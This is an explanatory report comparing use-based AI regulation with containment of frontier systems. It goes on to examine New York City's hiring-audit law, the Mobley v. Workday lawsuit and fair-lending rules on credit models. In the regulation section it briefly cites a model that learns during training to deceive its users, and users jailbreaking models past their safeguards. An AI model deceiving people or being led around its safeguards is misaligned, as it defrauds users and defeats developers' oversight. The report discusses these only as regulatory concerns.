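# Regulating AI by Its Uses or Containing Advanced Systems

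## What use-based regulation and containment are

Use-based regulation and containment are two approaches to governing artificial intelligence. Use-based regulation sets rules based on what people use an AI system for and the harm it causes in that use, regardless of the underlying technology. For example, a lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision. Containment covers measures that keep people from building, releasing or stealing advanced systems, or keep the systems from acting outside set limits. Examples include restrictions on the chips a company can buy and a laboratory's decision to control access to a dangerous model.

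News reports tend to group use-based regulation and containment together as "AI legislation". In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out that the media gave equal prominence to Colorado's 2024 law on biased automated decisions and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from the most capable models, though the two deal with entirely different harms. They also report that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Congress considered 158 bills that mentioned AI in the two years before February 2025 and passed no comprehensive law, according to a Brennan Center count cited in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025).

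### From training to harm

To train a large language model, a general-purpose system that can draft a letter, debug software or summarize a medical file, a company first needs chips, and very few firms can supply them. Nvidia has between 80 and 95 percent of the market for designing AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML builds all of the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading factories use. A government can therefore try to slow a foreign rival by restricting these exports, as the United States began to do in late 2022. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that such controls are blunt, because a chip embargo hinders climate modeling and medical research as much as weapons work.

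Most developers rent their computing power from a cloud provider, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The law can require the provider to check who its customers are, and the provider can cut a customer off immediately. Training also takes data. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect biometric data such as face scans, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has ordered firms that seriously misused data to delete whole models.

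The next stage is the training run. The usual measure of its size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, written in FLOP (10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros). Some researchers want to require developers to get a license for runs above a set size. After training, the developer can keep the model in-house, sell access through its own servers, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. A legislature can require safety tests before release, a public report on the results, or protection against theft.

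Next, a software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applications, and a hospital buys it to hire nurses. In AI law, a developer makes or sells an AI system and a deployer uses it on people or in a business. The hospital is the deployer, and the software firm is also a developer, even though it didn't train the underlying model. Lawmakers have the most context at this stage. They can limit differences in how the tool scores men and women, make the hospital keep records, or require a person to approve each rejection, though that person may approve it without really reviewing it. Agencies that regulate hiring, medical devices and car safety can often act under existing statutes.

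Finally, the nurse who never gets an interview might bring two kinds of complaint under US discrimination law. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice, such as marking down gaps in employment, disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it.

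If the same model had instead given a patient dangerous advice, the patient's claim would fall under tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries. Under negligence, a party pays only if it took too little care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Under either rule, a court still has to decide which party is responsible. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a system that dispenses false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the business offering it could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labeled it, and the user could have checked it. Tort theory puts the duty on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and reasonable people will disagree about who that was.

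The chain can also branch. Someone who asks the model how to make a poison still has to buy the ingredients, so online marketplaces are another place to intervene, and often the last one before anyone gets hurt.

### Triggers and limits

A use-based rule applies because of what the AI is used for, such as hiring at a hospital. A model-based rule applies because of some property of the model, such as training compute above 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, used that threshold. An entity-based rule applies because of a company's size or activity, such as how much it spends on AI research.

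Model-based and entity-based rules are not necessarily containment, though all three affect the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A rule's trigger determines only who has to comply. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents or face civil penalties. These disclosure duties may embarrass a developer into taking more care or show officials where to look, but they are not containment, because a company can meet them and keep training and releasing models.

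Containment does not need a statute either. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release because of its skill at hacking, and itself chose which businesses would get early access. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie treats this as a reason for British legislation, because a regulator accountable to Parliament should have made that decision rather than American executives.

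"Use-based" regulation can mean two things, as the policy writer Dean Ball explained in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. A legislature can write new rules for each use of AI, such as in classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. Or it can enforce laws on conduct regardless of the technology involved, treating fraud as fraud whatever tool was used. These approaches can lead to very different results. For example, the EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but a manager who reads an employee's face breaks no law. Ball preferred the conduct approach. He was responding to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had argued that regulating only "use" or "risk" often ends up covering far more activity than regulating the technology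 would.

### The case for regulating uses

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) argues that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it. US law put no burdens on TCP/IP, the protocol that carries data across the internet, or on the protocols beneath websites and email. Developers built on them freely, and anyone who used the resulting products to break the law was liable. Similarly, someone who injures another person with a hammer is liable, but there is no separate legal regime for making hammers. Civil rights, fraud, consumer protection and antitrust law contain no exception for AI, so Perault would put resources into enforcing them, for instance by training prosecutors. Perault would add new laws only where evidence shows a risk and the benefits outweigh the costs. Perault also argues that rules on development would not change the liability of a criminal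 who commits fraud with AI, and would fall hardest on startups, which cannot assign dozens of lawyers to compliance.

Perault is head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds AI companies, as Marketplace notes. Rules on development would raise costs for the kind of business the firm invests in. Similar views have reached the White House, whose adviser David Sacks came from venture capital; DHInsights places him alongside Silicon Valley investors who say that broad liability would discourage AI investment. In March 2026 the administration recommended that Congress stop states from regulating model development and from holding developers liable when third parties break the law with their systems, according to WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lawyers call it preemption when a higher level of government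 overrides the laws of a lower one. The recommendations are not binding, but if Congress adopted them, most of the remaining state rules would apply to deployers and users. Perault's essay does not ask for that protection from liability. The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also addresses the models themselves, calling for national security agencies to have enough technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do.

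The investors' interest is a reason to check their claims about cost, but many people without that interest also favor regulating uses. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares a fleet of heavy pickup trucks, driven at 10 miles an hour by careful adults, with small Fiats driven at 90 by inexperienced teenagers. The Fiats are more dangerous even though the trucks are more powerful. In the same way, a modest model in a sensitive job may do more damage than a huge one that is used only in a research lab.

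Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), three from universities and one from Microsoft Research, give the most careful version of this argument in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Older AI tools each did one job, and the jobs were similar enough to raise the same worries. Programs that scored borrowers and programs that scored tenants both raised concerns about fairness and explanation. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft contracts and produce code, which raise worries about age-appropriate content, client confidentiality and security holes. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size, which are a poor guide to any particular harm. Rules at the level of the model are therefore "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

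Another reason to regulate uses is that anyone can copy published weights. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor their use, but the law can still apply to a hospital that runs one. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), concluded that nobody who creates a model can ensure that it never does harm, any more than the maker of a web browser could. He argued that if creators are made liable anyway, only big businesses with large legal teams will create such tools.

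### The case for acting earlier

The fact that released copies cannot be recalled also supports containment, because they can only be stopped before release. Both camps also argue from the variety of uses. Jérémie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that nobody can count everything people will do with a system like ChatGPT, and that chasing the more extreme risks use by use is a losing game of whac-a-mole. Wang and colleagues conclude from the same variety that the model is the wrong target for regulation.

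Much of this disagreement is about whether a given harm depends on its setting. Curl and Rozenshtein find that it usually does. Detailed knowledge of virology, for example, can speed up a vaccine or a weapon, depending on who has it. Sexual images of children are harmful anywhere, so restricting a model's ability to produce them loses nothing of value. Timing also matters, because a court can award money years after an injury but cannot undo a death or rerun an election that a forgery swung. Under a system that acts after the harm, victims also bear the losses first, and those who have no lawyer, or whose losses are too small to sue over, may never recover anything.

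Only the developer can fix some faults. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a model that learns during training to deceive people. Its users can hardly detect that, let alone correct it, and they may be the ones it defrauds. Ritchie gives the more everyday example of jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Government can ask the frontier companies once to make their models resistant to it, or ask thousands of intermediaries who lack the expertise to do so. Ritchie answers arguments like Perault's hammer by pointing to cars, since the law governs how people drive and also requires a seatbelt in every vehicle. This seems right in that societies do regulate the design of some products, but it leaves open whether advanced AI should be one of them.

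Early action also has a weakness, because tests before release can miss what happens later. A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead, since a regulator could hardly predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when the system was certified.

### Regulating the company

Ball, who favored conduct rules in 2024, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, think models and uses are both poor triggers for regulating frontier risks. They would leave ordinary misuse largely to other laws, existing or new, and aim frontier regulation at the large companies developing frontier AI. They count five to ten such companies in the United States.

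They object to model-based triggers because they think training compute is becoming a worse proxy for danger. In September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer after the user asks a question. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Counting the compute is also contentious, because it is unclear whether the total should include the operations that generated artificial training data, or those of a failed run that the developer had to restart. Different states could count differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

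They think use-based rules can be more burdensome than Perault's side supposes. Their example is Texas's HB 1709, a bill under consideration until March 2025, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions such as hiring. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that a business might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the post.

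Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. It would exempt startups, which would largely address Perault's complaint about compliance costs. Regulators could also deal with dangers that are not properties of any model, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems. Banking law similarly regulates companies, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug already on sale rarely changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what covered companies would have to do, which could range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. The law would do little to contain advanced systems unless its requirements were closer to constant inspection.

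A company might split itself up to stay under the limit, but courts and bank regulators have long experience recognizing that tactic. The harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, beyond investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

Each camp also accuses the other of drawing attention away from what matters. Supporters of use-based regulation argue that focusing on the largest models takes attention and resources from the harms AI already does in ordinary settings. Frazier and Reddie see this danger in treating compute as the main test. Supporters of containment argue that policing many ordinary systems leaves regulators too little time for the gravest risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan come close to this argument when they warn about thresholds that cover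 too many models.

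## Biased hiring software in New York City and in Mobley v. Workday

Supporters of use-based regulation say that AI already does harm in ordinary settings such as hiring. Researchers test for hiring bias with a method from labor economics, in which they send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count who hears back. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms and found that applicants with distinctively White names heard back more often than those with distinctively Black names, by 1.6 percentage points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

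*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models as hiring managers. Each model decided whether to offer a phone interview to each candidate in 24,024 fictitious pairs, written for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose to interview candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It gave both candidates the same answer in about 94 percent of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it advanced only the White candidate 953 times.

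Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favored women, one of them by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct the models after their initial training first overshot and then improved, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap on race or gender. This is plausible, but their comparison includes only one earlier model.

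Results also depend on the model's task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. When told to act as an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions.

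Some of that gap came from the adjectives the researchers had used, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They then used the same descriptions in the male and female versions of 300 résumés. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models when they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four when they were told to act as a senior HR expert. An employer's software could therefore advance women slightly more often than men and also suggest paying them less.

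The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six downloadable models. Assertive language in a posting lowered the scores that models gave women, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every comparison goes the same way. Language that hinted at excluding people lowered the scores of non-White candidates much more, with effects of 0.65 to 0.76. However, the main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which real résumés seldom carry. A 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, which Keita and colleagues summarize, found that once prompts included realistic context, interview rates differed by up to 12 points in favor of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not remove these gaps.

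These experiments tested general-purpose models with prompts that researchers wrote, not the products that employers buy. Still, they show that knowing a tool uses AI is not enough to tell which way it is biased. Someone has to test the particular tool on the task it is used for, which is roughly what New York City decided to require.

### Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to make companies audit commercial hiring algorithms for bias. The city council passed *NYC Local Law 144* in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion, if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment.

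The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations: the employer considers only the tool's output, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors does not have to comply, even if another company using the same tool needs an audit.

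A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, if one is available, but the department's rules do not require the employer to offer an alternative. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

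Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a bad audit result, as the department confirms in its published answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). If an audit shows that a tool advances women at half the rate of men, the employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer may still be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law, and Local Law 144 preserves candidates' right to sue. The council was relying on publicity to drive job seekers away from employers with bad numbers, which would lead employers to demand fairer software.

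### The impact ratio

The main number in each audit is the impact ratio:

**impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group**

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. They do not have to calculate them for age or disability.

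Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a practice disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is only a guideline and does not settle whether an employer has broken the law. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose a tool favors White applicants by 2.12 points, as GPT-3.5-turbo did. If it advances half of the White applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is about 0.96, well above the threshold. If it advances only a tenth of the White applicants, the same gap gives a ratio of 0.79, just below the threshold.

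Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a disparity at the cutoff the employer actually uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the audit shows the groups as equal, each with a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

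Pooling causes a stranger problem. An audit may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on the pooled audit as long as it contributed some of its own data. Here is an invented example with two employers:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
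| Employer A | 40 of 400 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 90 of 500 (18%) | 147 of 500 (29.4%) | 1.63 |

At both employers, women advance at less than four-fifths the rate of men. In the pooled data, women do much better than men because most of the women applied to employer B, which advances a far larger share of everyone. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Both employers could post the pooled audit, which would give women a ratio of 1 and men a ratio of 0.61 under the city's formula, so a reader would conclude that the tool disadvantages men.

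Allowing pooling makes some sense because a small employer may have too few applicants for its own figures to be informative. But the auditor could publish each large employer's figures beside the pooled ones, and the rules do not require this.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked how many employers had posted audit reports or notices. In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the findings are less informative about retail or warehouse work.

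The researchers could not conclude from this that 95 percent of employers were breaking the law. A company with no audit on its website might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It might also have sent notices by email, or hidden a report where a student could not find it in half an hour. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer had to publish anything. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One company said that it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law.

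Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they found, only nine were below 0.8. There is reason to doubt that the tools are really that fair. In a companion study, people who conduct such audits said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. The law gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason not to post them, and withholding them may even be sensible legal advice. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be used as evidence in a much more expensive discrimination suit.

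*Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 conference paper by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, used a larger collection. The researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit from the law's first 16 months and found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. In this set, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure measures something different from the nine in 386, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53 percent. All of the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

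The paper's more damaging findings concern the audit data. Auditors may use "test data" when they have too few real applicants, and the department sets no standard for it. Some audits used scores from a random number generator, which cannot be used to measure how a tool treats people. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in audits that different employers had posted for tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring software. They could not establish why, though one possible explanation is that the employers' data was pooled. Readers of an employer's audit often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer.

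Most audits were also missing the race or sex of some applicants, who usually do not have to give it. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios. If *s* of a group's *n* known members were selected, and *x* more applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women were selected. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall from 40 to about 27 percent. With the men's rate still at 50 percent, the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53.

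On this worst-case assumption, 70 percent of the ratios the researchers could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the missing people will rarely all belong to one group. If the missing people resemble the applicants who answered, the figure is 28 percent. Some audits lacked this information for more than half of their applicants, but vendors still drew sweeping conclusions. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

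### Enforcement by complaint

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waits for complaints, so applicants have to notice that something is wrong. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), state auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

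City officials reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and the public posting. The city officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The companies had all published something, so they were probably among the more conscientious ones, and the review could not cover employers that had posted nothing.

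The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and check audits more thoroughly. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also did not commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

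Better enforcement could catch employers that post a defective audit or none. But officials still could not penalize an employer for a properly conducted audit with terrible results, and employers could still avoid the law by giving the score a little less weight. Wright and colleagues examined the law's first months and concluded that researchers could not tell whether it was reducing discrimination.

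### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers and doesn't require the vendor that built the tool to audit it. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued a vendor, Workday, in 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Workday sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organizations, some of which use its AI features to sort applications. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports Mobley's claim that the software shut him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him.

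American employment discrimination law is mainly about employers, but the federal statutes also cover an employer's agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in Northern California, allowed Mobley's case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the companies using its software. She was deciding only whether his allegations, if true, could support a claim. Without the ruling, Mobley would have had to sue more than 100 employers separately, and each could have blamed the software. Colorado has instead tried to divide responsibility between vendors and employers by statute.

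On May 16, 2025, Lin provisionally certified a "collective" for the claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the federal law that protects workers aged 40 and over. People must opt in to a collective, whereas a class action usually includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. Provisional certification let lawyers notify possible members, and more than 15,000 people joined. None of them could have learned about age bias from the audits New York City requires, because auditors do not have to examine age.

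Lin allowed claims under California law to go forward in June 2026. She found that Workday's headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for them, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. By September the plaintiffs had proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday said these classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years.

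Workday filed two responses on November 10, 2026. One opposes the proposed classes, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

### Who decided, and who was scored

Workday says it is a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court could only decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. The suit challenges three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with the job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the opening, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might want to contact. Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them.

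Mobley says the software rejected his applications before any employer considered them, while Workday says it made none of the decisions. Both could be right about different employers. One recruiter may read every application alongside its score, while another with 2,000 applications may never open the lowest-ranked ones. In the second case a person formally makes the decision, but the ranking largely determines who is considered. Workday's customers probably do not all use the software the same way, which helps its argument against a single class but does little to support its claim about who made the decisions.

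Workday also argues that most members of the collective cannot show that its AI affected them. To belong, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by the AI features, and Workday says "there is no evidence" of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

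That comparison reveals little, because most job applications end in rejection or silence whoever reads them, so both outcomes would appear at both sets of employers. Stronger evidence would be that older applicants were rejected at a higher rate, relative to younger ones, where the features were on. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the two sides exchanged does not include it, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. If that is accurate, the plaintiffs' case has a serious gap, similar to the one in the New York audits whose applicants never stated their race or sex.

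An applicant has almost no way to find out whether software produced a score. The employer knows which features it switched on, and the employer or Workday has the records of what the software did. A notice like New York's would at least tell an applicant that a tool was in use. A lawsuit has a large advantage over a disclosure law because it can force companies to hand over records that job seekers can't find on a careers page. So far, though, litigation has not produced the evidence that the age claim most needs.

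Pooling data across employers also complicates the dispute over whether thousands of people can sue together. Combined figures from hundreds of employers can hide bias at each of them, as in the example of employers A and B. They can also suggest bias where there is none, if older people apply more often to employers that reject nearly everyone. So Workday has a point when it says that its customers are too different to lump together. Comparing applicants within each employer, or within each type of job, and then combining the results would remove much of the problem, but it would require good data from every employer, including applicants' ages.

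If Lin accepts Workday's position in full, many of the 15,000 will probably give up. One rejected application is rarely worth the cost of a federal lawsuit, and one person's rejections are too few to show a statistical pattern. Suits by private applicants also matter more now that federal regulators have begun to abandon disparate impact. If Lin rejects Workday's position, the case could reach the question of whether the software discriminates, which no court has answered in more than three years of litigation. Lin has not ruled on Workday's arguments in the November filings and will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

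## Automated lending after the US credit regulator dropped disparate impact

American lenders were scoring applicants by formula decades before employers were. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974, long before New York adopted its audit rule. As later amended, the act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age, religion, national origin, marital status and a few other traits, whether the applicant wants a credit card or a business loan. It also gives applicants who are refused credit a right to know why, which rejected job applicants like Derek Mobley generally do not have.

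The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the act. For nearly 50 years Regulation B recognized liability for disparate impact as well as for intentional discrimination. The CFPB removed disparate impact liability with a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026.

### How a model disadvantages a group it cannot see

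A credit model predicts whether an applicant will repay. Developers train it on past loans and normally leave out race and sex, but other inputs differ between groups. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the gap in homeownership between Black and White Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022. A model that gives points for owning a home will therefore give them to White applicants far more often. Homeowners may be safer borrowers, so the input is not necessarily unfair. But renters who would have repaid also miss out on the points, and Black applicants are more likely to be in that group.

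Education works in a similar way. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared the online lender Upstart's prices for hypothetical applicants who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid almost $3,500 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University.

A model can also learn bias from past lending decisions. A model trained to imitate loan officers will reproduce their habits, including any habit of doubting people from certain neighborhoods. Training on repayment instead avoids part of this problem, but a lender only knows whether the people it approved repaid. If its officers accepted only the strongest applicants from one group, the model will have almost no examples of that group's ordinary borrowers.

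Credit files also contain less information about some people than others. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants. It estimated that making the scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. A lender cannot make them equally precise just by adjusting its formula, because the files lack the necessary information.

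*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) looked for discrimination in actual mortgage prices. It studied loans that were bought by the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or insured by a federal agency, so the lender bore little of the default risk and had little reason to charge riskier borrowers more. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates than White borrowers of equal risk, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year. Lenders that took applications online had gaps similar to other lenders' on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, and smaller gaps on federally insured loans. Automation therefore did not remove the disparity, but the study shows little sign that it made the disparity worse.

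Language models may be different. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 1,000 real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical White applicants. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. Telling the models to use no bias eliminated the approval gap, although similar simple instructions failed in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment. The mortgage experiment stated each applicant's race, which a lender's software would not normally do, so 120 points is a poor estimate of the gap borrowers face today.

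### The effects test and the duty to give reasons

Regulation B's version of disparate impact was called the effects test. A regulator or borrower first had to show that a practice disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could then defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, but could still lose if it could reasonably have met that need just as well by less discriminatory means. The official commentary gave the example of a minimum income for a type of loan. Such a rule excludes more women than men, but a lender could probably keep it if income was demonstrably related to repayment.

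The duty to give reasons is separate. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the principal reasons or explain how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help anyone.

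A lender using a traditional scorecard can easily identify the reasons for a refusal. Each factor earns a number of points, and the lender can report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the people it approved. But modern models may use hundreds of inputs whose effects depend on one another. Suppose a model takes 30 points off an applicant who has both a short job history and a credit card near its limit, but nothing off for either one alone. It is then unclear which of the two the lender should report as the reason for the refusal.

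A common answer uses Shapley values, a method from game theory. The lender adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the points lost when each arrives. If job history comes first, it costs 0 points and the card then costs 30. In the other order the figures are reversed. So each factor's share is:

**(0 + 30) ÷ 2 = 15 points**

The lender might therefore report two equal reasons, though fixing either one would restore all 30 points. The reasons also depend on the baseline, since an applicant may compare badly with the average approved borrower but well with the average applicant. Two honest lenders could therefore use the same model and give the same person different reasons. In 2022 the CFPB took the position that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender that cannot give them should not use the model.

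Accurate reasons for a refusal are useful to the applicant. Someone refused over a stranger's debt, for example, can correct the record. But an applicant cannot tell from a letter citing "length of employment" that this factor counts against women more than men, or that the lender had a better model available. Finding that out requires data on many applicants, which the effects test gave lenders a reason to collect.

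### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In this invented example of what lenders look for, a lender has two models that predict repayment almost equally well and tests each on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The ratio is the impact ratio that New York's auditors calculate.

| | First group approved | Second group approved | Ratio | Defaults among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
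| Model A | 600 (60%) | 420 (42%) | 0.70 | 51 of 1,020 (5.0%) |
| Model B | 580 (58%) | 490 (49%) | 0.84 | 55 of 1,070 (5.1%) |

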